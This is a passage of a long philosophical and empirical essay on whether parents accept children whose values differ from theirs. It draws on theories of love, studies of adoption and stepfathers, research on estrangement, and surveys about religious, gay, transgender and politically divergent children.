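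Despite their disagreement, Frankfurt and Velleman both think that love rules out substitutes. Frankfurt observes that someone who wants to help the poor can help one poor person instead of another, but a lover cannot switch to someone else, however similar. Velleman thinks that people who look for an equivalent to someone they love are treating dignity as a price. Both theories therefore explain, without relying on the child's opinions, why loving parents do not want to replace their child.

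### A child who becomes a murderer

Suppose that Ben kills a man for political reasons and, years later in prison, still thinks he was right. He has fallen below any plausible moral minimum, and his mother thinks so too, but he disagrees. How does this affect her attitudes toward him?

Her love could well survive. Frankfurt was only guessing about himself, and Sue Klebold is only one mother, but most of the theories allow for it. Ben's childhood still happened, which is what matters to Kolodny, and he still has value as an individual, which is what matters to Keller. The projects view gives the least support, because a mother who set out to raise a decent man has plainly failed. Velleman's theory offers less certain support than it first seems to. Ben can still care about things, but Velleman thinks we can drop our defences against other people because respect for us can restrain them, and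 a man who killed someone and would do it again gives others good reason to keep their defences up.

Ben's mother will probably be angry as well as grieving, and her anger need not mean that she has stopped loving him. Velleman says love leaves people open to hurt, anger, resentment and even hate. Brewer-Davis's idea that relationships create special reasons for anger also seems right. Ben's mother helped to make him who he is, and she has reasons to be angry with him that she does not have with a murderer she reads about.

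Whether Ben's mother has to visit him in prison is less clear. Velleman thinks we can easily love someone whose company we cannot stand, and that love does not require an ongoing desire to do the person good. On his view, she might still love Ben even if she never visited. Frankfurt would agree if she looked after Ben's interests in some other way, but not if she had stopped caring whether the other prisoners beat him. On Kolodny's account, her long history with Ben still gives her a reason to visit, however she feels that week.

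Approval is the easiest thing for her to give up, since none of these theories made love depend on it. She can pay for Ben's lawyer without harming anyone, but hiding him from the police could harm others. Suppose that hiding him would save him 20 units of welfare and cost other people an expected 100, mostly because he might kill again. With a *w* of 3, his gain counts as 60, so she should not hide him. She would need a *w* above 5 to justify it. Lange notes that, on some views, people may sometimes harm a stranger to provide a badly needed benefit for their own child. But whatever fixed weight she gives Ben's welfare, she should not hide him if he is dangerous enough.

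She also has good reason not to trust him with power. She might leave him money to live on after his release but refuse to make him guardian of his nieces or put him in charge of the family firm. Partiality gives extra weight to Ben's welfare, but giving him either role would put other people's welfare at risk. His values are very good evidence of how he would treat them, and her love for him doesn't change that evidence. Parents can therefore accept a child completely and still do everything they can to keep that child away from power.

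### Children not yet conceived

Douglas asks whether parents have the same reasons to favour a child they have not yet conceived as a child they already have. He imagines a couple who plan to have a child and win £10,000 in a lottery. They could give the money to a charity that educates poor children in Africa, but they save it for their future child's education. Most people would find this as acceptable as spending the money on a child they already had. Douglas argues that the usual justifications for parental partiality give less support to favouring the future child.

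The justifications that appeal to an existing relationship are the first to face difficulties. The couple have not agreed to care for the child or begun to create it. Douglas also doubts that they can love it, because love requires attachment to a particular individual. He describes another couple, Arama and Bram, who are about to have fertility treatment. A phone call from a friend makes Bram give his sperm sample 15 minutes late, so a different sperm fertilises the egg. The couple will now have a different child, but Douglas doubts that they would feel any loss, because they would regard the new child as a perfect replacement. Frankfurt says that he loved his children before they were born, but this need not contradict Douglas, since a child in the womb is already a particular individual.

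Even if prospective parents could love a future child, Douglas thinks their love would give them weaker reasons, because they and the child have no history of intimacy. He gives the example of two close friends who lose touch for several years. If one of them then asks the other to spend a weekend helping him move, she has some reason to agree, but less than when they talked every day. Parents are also genetically related to their future children, but Douglas thinks this relation is too weak to account for all of a parent's reasons.

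A defender might say the couple are preparing for duties they will have later. Similarly, if you know you will promise a colleague comments on a paper, you may already have reason to keep some time free. Douglas thinks this only partly supports the couple. Giving the lottery money away leaves them less to spend on their child, but it does not turn Femke into Edith, and they can still put the child first when they decide how to use what is left.

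Other justifications appeal to the good that partiality does. One is that parents know best what their children need, but prospective parents know very little about a child who does not yet exist. Douglas thinks that justifications based on love and parental projects apply better before conception, because partiality at that stage can promote both. A stable home may help a child develop the emotional intelligence that love between parent and child draws on, and a couple who want to raise a musician may have to start saving for lessons before the child is born. Still, he argues that these justifications are also weaker before conception than afterwards. He concludes that either parents have weaker reasons to favour children they have not yet conceived, or philosophers have overlooked some of parents' reasons.

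## Whether genetic kinship is needed: adoption, step-families and chosen kin

Parents who stand by a difficult son often say that he is their flesh and blood. If that is their real reason, it would explain why his values make so little difference, since changing his religion would not change his ancestry. We would also expect adoptive parents and step-parents to be less accepting, because they have no genetic tie to the children they raise.

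### How far a genetic tie reaches

Evolutionary explanations of parental care usually start from a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is what the help costs the helper and *b* is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that a rare gene in one of them is also present in the other through recent descent. It is 1/2 for a parent and child and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild. (All humans have nearly the same DNA, but genes that everyone carries make no difference to the rule. Hanson uses "genes" more broadly, but here the word means stretches of DNA.)

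Suppose a woman has one fewer child because she helps a relative, and the relative has three more. If the relative is her daughter, relatedness times benefit (*r* × *b*) is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. For a granddaughter, it is 0.75, so selection works against helping. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* summarises kin selection theory as predicting that parents will invest more in closer relatives when the costs and benefits are the same.

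Relatedness (*r*) falls quickly down a family line. It is 1/8 for a great-grandchild and 1/1,024 for a descendant ten generations away. Ten generations take between 250 and 300 years, so 1/1,024 is the relatedness between someone alive now and a descendant living around 2300. Suppose a mother counts her child's welfare three times as heavily as a stranger's, and all of the extra weight comes from kinship and shrinks in proportion to relatedness. She would then count the welfare of her descendant in 2300 about 1.004 times as heavily as a stranger's. That descendant may well have inherited none of her DNA, because DNA passes down in long stretches.

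She might reply that she will have many descendants by then. If each of them has two children, there will be 1,024 in the tenth generation, and their shares of her genes will add up to as much as she had. But each of those people will also have about a thousand other ancestors from her generation who are just as closely related to them. Kinship therefore connects her slightly to a large part of the future population but gives her hardly any special tie to anyone in it. It connects a childless only child even less, yet nobody thinks such a person has no reason to care what happens in 2300.

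Hamilton's rule describes which tendencies spread, but it gives no one a reason to act on them. If it did, a man who could donate sperm with no loss to himself would have an overwhelming reason to do so every week. The rule also doesn't imply that parents feel anything about genes. Parents can't perceive DNA, so any inherited tendency to care for a child must respond to cues, such as a baby who cries at night and calms when picked up. An adopted newborn provides most of those cues.

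### Eight reasons for wanting a genetic child

Most people who want children want genetically related ones. In *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child* (2014), Rulli describes at least eight reasons they give and thinks that only one carries much weight. Rulli imagines that you have just decided to become a parent when you learn that someone has left a healthy newborn at the local fire station. You could adopt this baby easily and cheaply, or conceive one. Rulli assumes that you have some duty to adopt, because the baby badly needs parents, and asks whether your preference for a genetic child could outweigh it. People may put their own interests first to some extent, but not so far as to let a toddler drown to save their designer shoes. Only interests central to a person's life, which Rulli calls projects, could outweigh such a duty.

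Wanting a child who looks like you is too trivial to qualify. Wanting a family resemblance is more serious, because looking alike marks people as a family. But Rulli doubts that a couple would choose to adopt even if the adopted child would resemble them more than their biological child would, and concludes that they value resemblance as a sign of the genetic tie. If so, resemblance cannot explain why the tie is valuable.

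Some couples want a biological child as an expression of their love for each other, and some people hope to live on through their descendants. Rulli replies that the best part of a couple's love is their shared values and commitments, which an adopted child can grow up with. An adopted child can also carry on a family's language and customs. Anyone who hopes for genetic immortality will be disappointed, since their share of a descendant's genes halves with each generation. The wish to create a person is no better a reason to have a biological child, because nobody admires a man for fathering many children he has never met, and people can raise a child without creating one.

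The genetic tie may matter for its own sake. Rulli describes two couples who leave hospital with each other's newborns by mistake. Most people would say both couples have the wrong child, and Rulli grants that each couple has some reason to prefer their genetic child. Kolodny has suggested that such a reason might resemble the one people have to care about their own future selves. But if genes justify partiality, a mother could justifiably give her biological son more than her adopted daughter, which Rulli finds reprehensible. Defenders can say that genes stop mattering once both children are hers. Rulli answers that a tie that doesn't affect how she should treat her children is too slight to be a project.

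That answer seems too quick, because a reason can matter a great deal when someone is making a choice and stop mattering afterwards. A woman might have good reason to look for a husband who speaks her first language, but no reason to love her husband less if she marries a man who doesn't. The preference for a genetic child may therefore be weightier than Rulli allows. Still, both sides agree that parents have no less reason to care about a child they have already adopted, and this is the point that matters for acceptance.

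The wish to be pregnant is the one reason to conceive rather than adopt that withstands criticism. Some women see pregnancy as central to their lives, and adoption cannot provide it. Rulli thinks this wish might permit a woman to conceive one child, after which she will have had the experience. But it is not a reason to want a genetic child, since a woman can carry a baby conceived from a donor's egg.

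The remaining reason, psychological similarity, is the most relevant to values. Parents may hope for a child who shares their temperament and outlook, and genes make that somewhat more likely. Rulli imagines two musicians who long for a musical child. If the wish is central to their lives, a child with no ear for music will disappoint them, and Rulli thinks good parents would not feel that disappointment. If they can be happy without a musical child, the wish was not central. Genes don't guarantee similarity either, since a biological child may be tone-deaf and an adopted one may play the cello beautifully.

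Rulli allows parents to be disappointed when a child is ill, because they are sad on the child's behalf. Many religious parents would see a child's loss of faith the same way. A father who fears for his son's soul is disappointed for his son's sake, unlike a musician who wanted a duet partner. But even the musician hardly seems a bad parent for feeling a pang at other children's recitals. A more plausible requirement is only that parents, even when disappointed, not want a different child.

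### Adopted children

In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), the sociologist Laura Hamilton, with Cheng and Powell, compared 161 families headed by two adoptive parents with other American families, using a national survey that followed children through kindergarten and first grade. The adoptive couples invested more time and money in their children than any other type of family did, partly because they were richer and better educated. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that adoptive couples invested about as much as couples raising their biological children.

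Parents who have both adopted and biological children allow a closer comparison, because the siblings share a home and an income. In American time diaries from 2007 to 2018, these parents spent less time each day with their adopted children than with their biological ones, including less time one-on-one. They showed less favouritism over schools. In about nine families in ten, either all the siblings went to private school or none did, but when parents sent only some of them, the adopted child was more likely to miss out. Other parents have spent more on the adopted child, apparently because adopted children more often needed help with drugs, alcohol or mental illness. So the advantage adopted children have in comparisons across families may come from the kind of people who adopt, and it doesn't rule out a modest preference for biological children within a family.

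People who adopt are unusual. Many have wanted a child for years, and agencies interview them, check their finances and criminal records, and turn some of them away. Nobody screens couples who conceive by accident. A fair test would assign babies to parents at random. Without one, the American comparisons show that people can be devoted to children who are not related to them, but not that the average person would be.

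Adopting girls was common in Taiwan under Japanese rule, which had no modern adoption agencies. Between 1895 and 1945, the colonial government kept a register for every household, and police checked it at least twice a year. In *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018) used these registers to follow 31,066 girls and women, including 1,897 who had joined families that were not close relatives. Girls had to survive long enough to be adopted, which could make adoption look safer than it was, so the researchers counted the years before a girl's adoption as years lived by a biological daughter. Adopted girls still had about a 30% lower risk of death than daughters who stayed with their biological parents.

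Some of these families adopted a girl as a future wife for their son. She would bear their grandchildren, so kin selection predicts that they would look after her better than families who adopted for other reasons. But girls adopted for other reasons were less likely to die. Their risk of death was about 40% lower than that of biological daughters, compared with about 23% lower for future daughters-in-law.

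These figures are weak evidence of affection. Mattison and colleagues suggest that parents may have neglected their biological daughters, who would cost them a dowry and then leave to continue another family's line. Adopted girls could mind younger children or support the couple in old age, sometimes through prostitution. Parents commonly beat both adopted and biological children. Still, the registers are evidence against the idea that parents need a genetic tie to keep a child alive. Nobody had screened the families, but they had sought out the girls they took in.

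### Stepchildren

A stepfather usually takes on a child because he wants to live with the child's mother. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*, describe his care as a form of courtship and report similar behaviour in birds that feed a new mate's chicks. They find that step-parents do invest in the children, but on average less than birth parents do. American households with stepmothers spend less on children's food and medical check-ups. Step-grandparents are also less likely to do a great deal for grandchildren, although *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* also reports, oddly, that biological grandparents are more likely to do nothing at all.

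The best-known evidence concerns killings. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson called the worse treatment of stepchildren the "Cinderella effect", and claimed that stepfathers beat young children to death at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. In *Child homicides by stepfathers*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson explain how much such figures depend on the number of stepfathers in the population. Between 1977 and 1990, genetic fathers in England and Wales killed 247 children under five and stepfathers killed 131, a ratio of 1.89 to 1. According to a household survey, 16.8 times as many young children lived with both natural parents as with a stepfather. Dividing 16.8 by 1.89 gives a risk from stepfathers about nine times that from genetic fathers.

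Daly and Wilson thought that the survey had wrongly counted some genetic fathers as stepfathers because they married the mother after the child was born. They later lowered their estimate of the share of young children living with a stepfather from 5% to under 1%. For the same number of deaths, the lower estimate raises the risk to more than 50 times that of children living with a genetic father.

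Nobes and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2000 to 2015 with better population figures from three large surveys. They also noticed that police often record a mother's boyfriend as a stepfather even if he lives elsewhere and barely knows the child, while household surveys do not count such men. Stepfathers also tend to be younger than genetic fathers, and young men are more likely to kill a child, whether or not they are related to the child.

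| Children under five in England and Wales | Risk from stepfathers, as a multiple of the risk from genetic fathers |
|---|---|
| 1977–1990, assuming 5% live with a stepfather | 9 |
| 1977–1990, assuming under 1% do | over 50 |
| 2000–2015, all recorded killings by fathers | 16 |
| 2000–2015, only fathers living with the child | 11 |
| The same, adjusted for the father's age | 6 |

The last figure is based on only 11 stepfathers, and the true multiple could plausibly be from about 3 to 12. Stepfathers who lived with a child aged five or over posed no extra risk, though the analysis included only three who had killed a child of that age.

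Daly (2022) replies in *"Cinderella Effects" in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large* that Nobes and colleagues made factual errors, and that studies in several countries have found a hundredfold risk of fatal beatings. In *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"*, Nobes (2023) agrees that young stepchildren are in more danger, but thinks that other differences between stepfathers and genetic fathers probably explain most or all of it. The extra risk to young children looks real whichever estimate is right. Its cause is much harder to establish, because stepfathers differ from genetic fathers in many ways besides being unrelated to the child.

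In North American samples of abusive homes that contained both stepchildren and the couple's own children, the abuser had singled out the stepchildren in 38 of 42 homes. This gives Daly's side a good reply to the suggestion that stepfathers are simply poorer or more violent men, since such men ought to endanger every child in the house. It still does not isolate the effect of genes, because the abusers had usually known their own children from birth and had met their stepchildren later.

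Nobes and colleagues suspect that the first year of a man's relationship with a child is the most dangerous, before he has formed a bond with the child. For a genetic father that year begins at birth, but for a stepfather it can begin when the child is any age. Genetic fathers killed 111 children in the child's first year and 22 in the second, while stepfathers killed 11 in the first and 21 in the second. The homicide records do not show how long the men had known their victims, so the researchers could not test this explanation.

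Daly and Perry doubt that bonding from birth would close the gap. They cite observations from a village in Trinidad, where men who had moved in with women already pregnant by someone else were more hostile to the children than other stepfathers. They also describe a New Zealand man who had lived with a baby since birth, killed him at five months, and told the police, "He's just not mine." Only a handful of the Trinidadian men had moved in before the birth, and the New Zealand killing happened within the first year, so neither example settles the dispute. But the New Zealand man's words are a rare record of someone failing to accept a child specifically because they were not related.

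Such failures are extremely rare. Canadian data put the rate of fatal beatings by stepfathers at more than 120 times the rate for birth fathers, but even so, stepfathers beat to death fewer than one in 3,000 of the preschool stepchildren living with them each year. Daly and Perry stress that most relationships between step-parents and stepchildren are not toxic. They do not think natural selection ever favoured killing stepchildren in humans, and treat the killings as a harmful by-product of a general preference for one's own children. Step-relationships that have lasted longer also tend to be better, though perhaps only because unhappy stepfamilies break up sooner.

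Adopted children generally suffer less from the trouble seen in step-families, which suggests that the lack of a genetic tie is not its main cause. Adoptive parents set out to raise a child, whereas many step-parents take one on because they want to be with the child's parent. Wanting to be this child's parent therefore seems to matter more than being related, although adoptive parents are also screened, which explains some unknown part of the difference.

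### Chosen kin

Some people build families without genetic relatives or step-relatives. The anthropologist Kath Weston interviewed 80 lesbians and gay men in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1980s for *Families We Choose* (1991). Many had lost their relatives' support after coming out, or feared that they would. They counted friends, lovers and former lovers as family, and relied on them for what other people expect from relatives, such as care in illness and somewhere to go at Christmas.

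These families are good evidence that lasting devotion does not need genes, but they don't show much about whether it needs shared values, because their members chose one another. A man whose parents threw him out for being gay is likely to grow close to others who have been through the same thing and agree that his parents were wrong. Their bond may depend on that agreement in a way that his parents' love was never supposed to. Testing this would require following groups in which one member converts to a church that condemns the rest.

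Chosen kin are also mostly of the same generation. They can be glad they met, but none of them brought the others into the world, so none of them can regret doing so.

### Children raised by mistake

Unlike adoptive parents, who know from the start that the child is not related to them, parents who take home the wrong baby don't know this at first. If they find out, they have to decide whether to try to exchange the child they have for the one who is genetically theirs, a choice hardly any other parents face.

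In 1994, a clinic in Cannes mistakenly gave Sophie Serrano another couple's daughter, and she learned of the mistake about ten years later. The two families met, and each kept the girl it had raised. In California, Daphna and Alexander Cardinale discovered within months that a fertility clinic had given them another couple's embryo. That couple had given birth to the Cardinales' genetic daughter, and the families exchanged the babies when they were about four months old. The families stayed close so that both couples could remain in both girls' lives.

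The obvious difference between these cases is how long the parents had been raising the child. After ten years, each girl had a history with the parents who had raised her, and her genetic parents were strangers. After four months, the families had much less history to weigh against the genetic tie. The Cardinales may have thought that the other couple had a right to the baby they had been raising, so their decision does not show that they wanted to be rid of her. By staying close, they avoided losing her altogether.

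Krystena Murray, an American, gave birth to another couple's genetic son in 2023 after a clinic's mistake. She wanted to keep him, but gave him up at five months after the couple sued for custody. They had set out to have a child, and he had come from their embryo. Their claim shows that a genetic tie can move people strongly before they have cared for the child, at least when they were already hoping to be parents. Murray's wish to keep him shows that carrying a baby and looking after him for a few months can create an attachment that lasts even after learning that he is genetically someone else's. We can't tell what most parents would do from three cases that reached the newspapers, and fear of the courts influenced at least one of them.

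Genes seem to matter most at the start, when people are deciding which child to have or which newborn to take home. Years of care can then hold a family together without a genetic tie, especially if the parents wanted the child. This is encouraging for adoptive families but less helpful for distant descendants, because by 2300 the genetic tie will have almost vanished and nobody alive today will have cared for the people living then. People today can still want successors and prepare for them, as a couple prepares a room for a child they have not yet met, although the couple expects to raise that child.

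## When parents and children break over religion, sexuality or politics

Shared genes seem to matter little once a family has formed, but shared values may matter more, since some parents lose touch with their grown children over religion, sexuality or politics. Researchers have studied these families closely over the past decade, but nearly all of their evidence is about contact, and a mother who has not spoken to her son for a year may still be very glad that he was born.

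### What parents want their children to value

In autumn 2022, Pew Research Center asked 3,757 American parents of children under 18 what kind of adults they hoped their children would become. Minkin and Horowitz (2023), in *Parenting in America Today*, report how many parents thought each of these things extremely or very important:

| Hope for the child as an adult | Share of parents |
|---|---|
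| Is honest and ethical | 94% |
| Is hardworking | 88% |
| Helps others in need | 81% |
| Accepts people who are different | 80% |
| Is ambitious | 65% |
| Shares the parent's religious beliefs | 35% |
| Shares the parent's political beliefs | 16% |

Most parents seem to care a great deal about their children's basic decency and much less about their religion or political party. Only 4% thought it extremely important that their children share their politics, and Republicans cared about this no more than Democrats did.

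Some parents care far more than average whether their children share their religion. Pew Research Center found that 70% of White evangelical parents considered it very important that their children share their beliefs, compared with 53% of Black Protestants, 35% of Catholics and 8% of parents with no religion. Among parents who attend services at least weekly, 76% thought it very important, compared with 21% of those who go less often.

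The survey probably understates how much parents care about agreement. Parents who want their children to be ethical can differ about what that means, and a father who believes that abortion is murder may not think a daughter who has had one is ethical. Parents may also be relaxed about political disagreement because they have had so little of it at home. According to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children*, a 2019 survey of 1,811 pairs of parents and teenagers found that 89% of Democratic parents and 81% of Republican parents had a teenager who leaned the same way. Protestant and Catholic parents had passed on their religion about as often.

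### Why values predicted estrangement and crime did not

Megan Gilligan, Jill Suitor and Karl Pillemer wanted to know why a mother loses touch with one grown child but not with the others. Their 2015 study covered 2,013 mother-child pairs in about 560 American families. The mothers were between 65 and 75 and had at least two living adult children. *Estrangement likely when adult child does not share mother's values, study finds* (2015), a summary from Gilligan's university, defines a pair as estranged if mother and child had no contact, or if they had very little and the mother also called the relationship very distant emotionally. About 38% of the estrangements involved no contact.

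Sixty-four of the families had an estranged child, and hardly any had more than one. About one in ten mothers was estranged from a child, but only roughly 3% of mother-child pairs were estranged.

The researchers compared how well two things predicted estrangement. One was a difference in values, as the mother reported it, and the other was the child breaking society's rules through crime or drug or alcohol abuse. A difference in values strongly predicted estrangement, while breaking the rules did not raise the risk. The researchers did not count serious violent crimes, so the study provides no evidence about parents whose child has killed someone.

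One 75-year-old mother, a devout Catholic, had little contact with a son who had divorced and remarried. Her other two children had both been arrested for drunk driving and had a history of substance abuse, but this did not bother her. She considered one of them her success story because he was married.

Gilligan argues in The Conversation's *Why do some moms cut ties with their kids?* that the relationship suffers when a child violates something central to the mother's sense of who she is. It may also matter that children who break the law often agree with their mothers about right and wrong. A son arrested for drunk driving may be ashamed and may need his mother's help. The son who remarried presumably thought he had done nothing wrong.

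"Values" had a broad meaning in this study. Gilligan mentions one mother disappointed by her daughter's work ethic and another upset by her son's repeated dishonesty. Nearly all the parents Pew surveyed wanted their children to be honest, so a mother who withdraws from a son who lies to her is not reacting to the kind of difference people usually mean when they talk about tolerating a child's values.

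Estrangement can remain uncommon even when a strong predictor of it is present. If a clash of values multiplied the odds of estrangement by five, a number chosen purely for illustration, the risk would rise from 3% to about 13%. Roughly seven in eight of the children who clashed with their mothers would still not be estranged.

It is also unclear whether the difference in values or the estrangement came first. A mother who has not heard from her son for a year may come to believe that they never had much in common. Siblings often confirmed that an estrangement was real, but this does not establish its cause. Gilligan suspects that some children pulled away because their mothers criticised them. Some factors that keep families in touch are also unrelated to the child's values. Widowed and divorced mothers were more likely than married ones to have an estranged child, perhaps because fathers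 help maintain contact.

Values also affect relationships that have not broken down. In *My Pride and Joy?*, Suitor and Gilligan (2016) studied 381 older mothers and their 1,421 adult children, looking at which children the mothers felt closest to, were proudest of, argued with most and found most disappointing. Similarity of values was the most prominent of the predictors they compared. Hoellger (2020) measured the values of parents and adult children with a standard questionnaire and found less consistent results. Parents and children with similar values did not confide in each other more. Fathers were more satisfied with the relationship when a child's values were close to their own, but mothers were not. Similarity went with more frequent contact only between mothers and sons. Some of the effect in the American studies may therefore come from how similar mothers believe their children's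 values are to their own, rather than how similar they actually are.

### Who ends contact

The best national estimates come from an American survey that has followed parents and their children for decades, which the sociologist Rin Reczek and two colleagues analysed in 2022. Reczek recalls in *I talked to 68 adults who went no-contact with their families* (2026) that 26% of adult children had gone through a period of estrangement from their father, but only 6% from their mother. In later rounds of the survey, 81% of the children estranged from a mother were back in touch with her, as were 69% of those estranged from a father. According to *Adult children more likely to be estranged from dad than mom* (2022), Reczek was surprised that so many estrangements had ended, but could not tell from the data why they ended or whether the reunions lasted.

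Differences in values are unlikely to explain why children lose touch with fathers four times as often as with mothers. Husbands and wives tend to have similar views on religion and politics, so a child who rejects the father's views often rejects the mother's as well. Divorce is a more plausible explanation, since children usually live mainly with their mother afterwards.

Older mothers' estrangements from their children seem to be harder to end. Gilligan (2022) reports that they usually last, even when the mother falls ill or loses her husband. This is consistent with the national survey, in which children were 26 on average when they first became estranged from their mother. Many people who quarrel with a parent in their twenties make up later, so the estrangements that remain when the mother is 70 are likely to be the ones that neither side could mend.

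Both generations agree that children end contact more often than parents do. In a YouGov poll of 4,395 American adults in the summer of 2025, 16% said they were estranged from a parent and 10% from a child.

| | People estranged from a parent | People estranged from a child |
|---|---|---|
| Say they ended the relationship | 38% | 13% |
| Say the other person ended it | 20% | 46% |
| Would consider reconciling | 35% | 70% |

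Parents most often blamed lies or betrayal (24%), conflicting values or lifestyle (21%) and the fallout from a divorce (20%). Children most often blamed manipulative behaviour (34%), abuse (34%) and lies or betrayal (31%). Multiplying these percentages gives rough estimates that 3% of American adults are estranged from a parent who, by their account, ended the relationship, and that 2% are estranged from a child and give values or lifestyle as a reason.

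Much of the research on estrangement therefore shows whether children will put up with their parents, not whether parents accept their children. The two can differ within one family. For example, a father can be delighted that his daughter exists and still treat her so badly that she stops answering his calls.

Reczek's recent interviews with 68 people who had cut off a relative contain several cases like this. Luna, 26, stopped speaking to her father because he insisted on obedience. Reczek thinks such families disagree about what relatives owe each other. Luna's father believed that family ties are permanent and give a father authority, while Luna thought that even a father has to earn a relationship with his daughter by treating her with respect. This is also a difference in values, but it concerns the family itself, and few parents would mention it if a pollster asked how their children's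 values differed from theirs.

Gill, Barker and Nienhuis (2026), in *From strain to estrangement*, object that many families have these same disagreements and stay in touch. They looked to personality for an explanation, surveying 368 parents and 152 adult children from an online support group for families under strain. Children who scored higher on openness, a trait that other research links to tolerance of different values, were less likely to have cut off a parent. Extraverted parents were more likely to have been cut off. No estranged parent in the study said they had started the estrangement, but parents who have disowned a child have little reason to join a support group for people who miss their children.

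Small interview studies have the same weakness. *From family estrangement to empowered exits* (Nica, 2025) reports interviews with 26 adult children and four mothers, most of them recruited through similar groups. All the children described some form of abuse in early life, usually emotional, while the mothers were mostly confused about why their children had left. Reczek points out that no study has tracked the rate of estrangement over time, so we don't know whether it is rising, as Nica writes.

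### Religion and shunning

Most religious parents decide for themselves how to treat a child who leaves the faith, but some communities have rules about it. Jehovah's Witnesses cut off nearly all social contact with baptised members who leave or whom the elders expel for serious sins they do not repent. A teenager who lives at home still eats with the family, but once a child has moved out, parents are supposed to limit contact to necessary family business. In 2024 the organisation relaxed its rules slightly, so members may now briefly greet many of the people they used to ignore.

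The Amish shun people who leave after baptism, which they receive as young adults. In strict communities, relatives may talk to a shunned person but refuse to eat at the same table or take anything from their hand.

These rules do not depend closely on what a child believes. An Amish boy who leaves at 17, before baptism, can usually visit his parents freely. If his brother is baptised at 19 and leaves at 20, the community shuns him for breaking his baptismal vow, even if the brothers agree about everything. We also cannot learn much from the rules about what a parent feels. A mother who keeps seeing a shunned son may face discipline herself, so a mother who stops speaking to her son may only be afraid of losing everyone else she knows.

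Communities that practise shunning also describe it as a way of bringing people back, and they lift it if the person repents. This suggests that parents who follow the rule still want the son they have, rather than a different one.

Some Orthodox Jewish families have sat shiva, the week of mourning after a death, for a living child who converted or married a non-Jew, though Jewish law does not require it. The practice is brutal, but parents mourn a child because they feel the loss, so they probably do not wish the child had never been born.

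Breaks over religion must be much less common than departures from it. Pew found that 21% of Americans raised Protestant were no longer Protestant as adults, and 38% of those raised Catholic were no longer Catholic. Only about 6% of adult children had ever been estranged from their mother, so even if religion caused every break, most people who left their childhood religion must have stayed in touch with her.

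A 2019 survey of 1,035 estranged American mothers, described in Popular Science's *The troubling rise of family estrangement*, gives the same impression. Just over a third mentioned a disagreement about values, but very few mentioned religion or the child's sexuality. About 62% said the child's mental health or addiction had played a part. The mothers came from a mailing list for people seeking support, and most blamed something other than their own behaviour. A mother who had thrown out a gay son might not have joined the list, or might have described the estrangement differently.

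Religion probably does more damage in families that hold their beliefs rigidly. Nica cites earlier research that found such families are prone to break when a child challenges their political, moral or religious ideals. This fits Pew's finding that shared faith matters a great deal to some parents and hardly at all to others, so national averages will understate the risk for a doubting child in a strict home.

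### Gay and transgender children

A mother who thinks homosexuality is wrong and a gay son who thinks it isn't have different values, even though being gay is not itself a value. The disagreement matters a great deal to both of them, and he can't settle it by changing whom he loves.

Far fewer Americans now expect to be upset by having a gay child. In a 1985 poll for the Los Angeles Times, 89% of adults said they would be upset, including 64% who would be very upset. By 2015, Pew Research Center found that 57% would not be upset. When the research organisation NORC repeated the 1985 question in 2024, 14% of adults said they would be very upset by a gay or lesbian child and another 20% somewhat upset, according to its *Gay and Lesbian People Experience Greater Acceptance Today Than 1985* (2024). A transgender or nonbinary child would upset 48%. In a British poll reported in PinkNews' *Labour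 voters most likely to be 'disappointed or angry'* (2025), 44% of men and 33% of women said a transgender child would upset them.

Many of the American parents who are no longer upset have stopped disagreeing with their children. Over the same period, the share of adults who thought that sex between people of the same sex is always wrong fell from 67% to 24%. The headline figures do not separate out the parents who still disapprove, so they cannot show whether parents have learned to accept children whose conduct they condemn.

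People who say they would be upset would not necessarily reject the child. In a 2025 Verasight poll, *A majority would support a family member coming out as trans or nonbinary*, 62% of Americans said they would support such a relative and 16% said they would not. This 62% and the 48% in NORC's poll who said they would be upset add up to more than 100%. The two polls asked different people about different relatives, but unless opinion changed quickly between them, some people must expect to be both upset and supportive.

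Parents can also be uncomfortable about having a gay child because they fear for the child. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 18,000 adults in 15 middle-income countries, about nine in ten or more in Ghana, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Turkey said they would be uncomfortable having a gay son or daughter. The report, *Many in middle-income countries are uncomfortable* (2025), notes that some respondents may have been thinking of the child's safety. All of those countries except Turkey have laws against homosexuality.

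Another weakness of these polls is that most respondents have to imagine the child they are asked about. In an American poll by The Trevor Project (2023), a charity for LGBTQ young people, parents expressed more comfort than non-parents with the idea of having each kind of LGBTQ child the poll asked about. Thinking of a real child may make the prospect less alarming, but parents and non-parents also differ in age and other ways.

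Real families have mostly done better than the polls from the 1980s might suggest. Pew surveyed gay men and lesbians in 2013. About two-thirds had told their mother about their sexuality, and about half had told their father. Most of those who had told a parent said the relationship had stayed the same or grown stronger, and very few said it had weakened. Children who expected a bad reaction were presumably less likely to tell their parents, so the figures look better than they would if everyone had. According to SciTechDaily's report on Reczek's national study, gay and lesbian children were 86% more likely than heterosexual ones to have been estranged from their father, but no more likely to have been estranged from their mother.

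Some parents reject a gay or transgender child outright, and some of these children later build chosen families. In *You Know What?*, the columnist Brynn Tannehill (2026) defends adult children who cut off such parents, asking why anyone should keep up ties with parents who want them or their children not to exist. If that description is literally true, these parents do not accept their child in even the minimal sense.

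But people can use these words for two different wishes. A father might wish that his transgender daughter had never been born, or he might wish that she were not transgender. The second wish is compatible with accepting her, but this may not comfort her much. If being transgender has shaped her friendships, work and marriage, the person he is wishing for has little in common with the daughter he has, as in Adams's example of Helen Keller.

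### How often politics is the real cause

Politics seems to break up fewer families than news coverage might suggest. It was not among the three reasons given most often by the estranged parents YouGov surveyed, so at most about a fifth of them can have blamed it, unless they counted it under values or lifestyle. It was not among the children's top three either. In the survey of 1,035 mothers, politics was one of several topics, including how to bring up children, that were grouped as "other" disagreements.

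Pew's findings suggest two reasons for this. Few parents care very much whether their children share their politics, and most teenagers do share them. Both could change as children grow up and move away, but it helps many families that the children still share their parents' party at 17.

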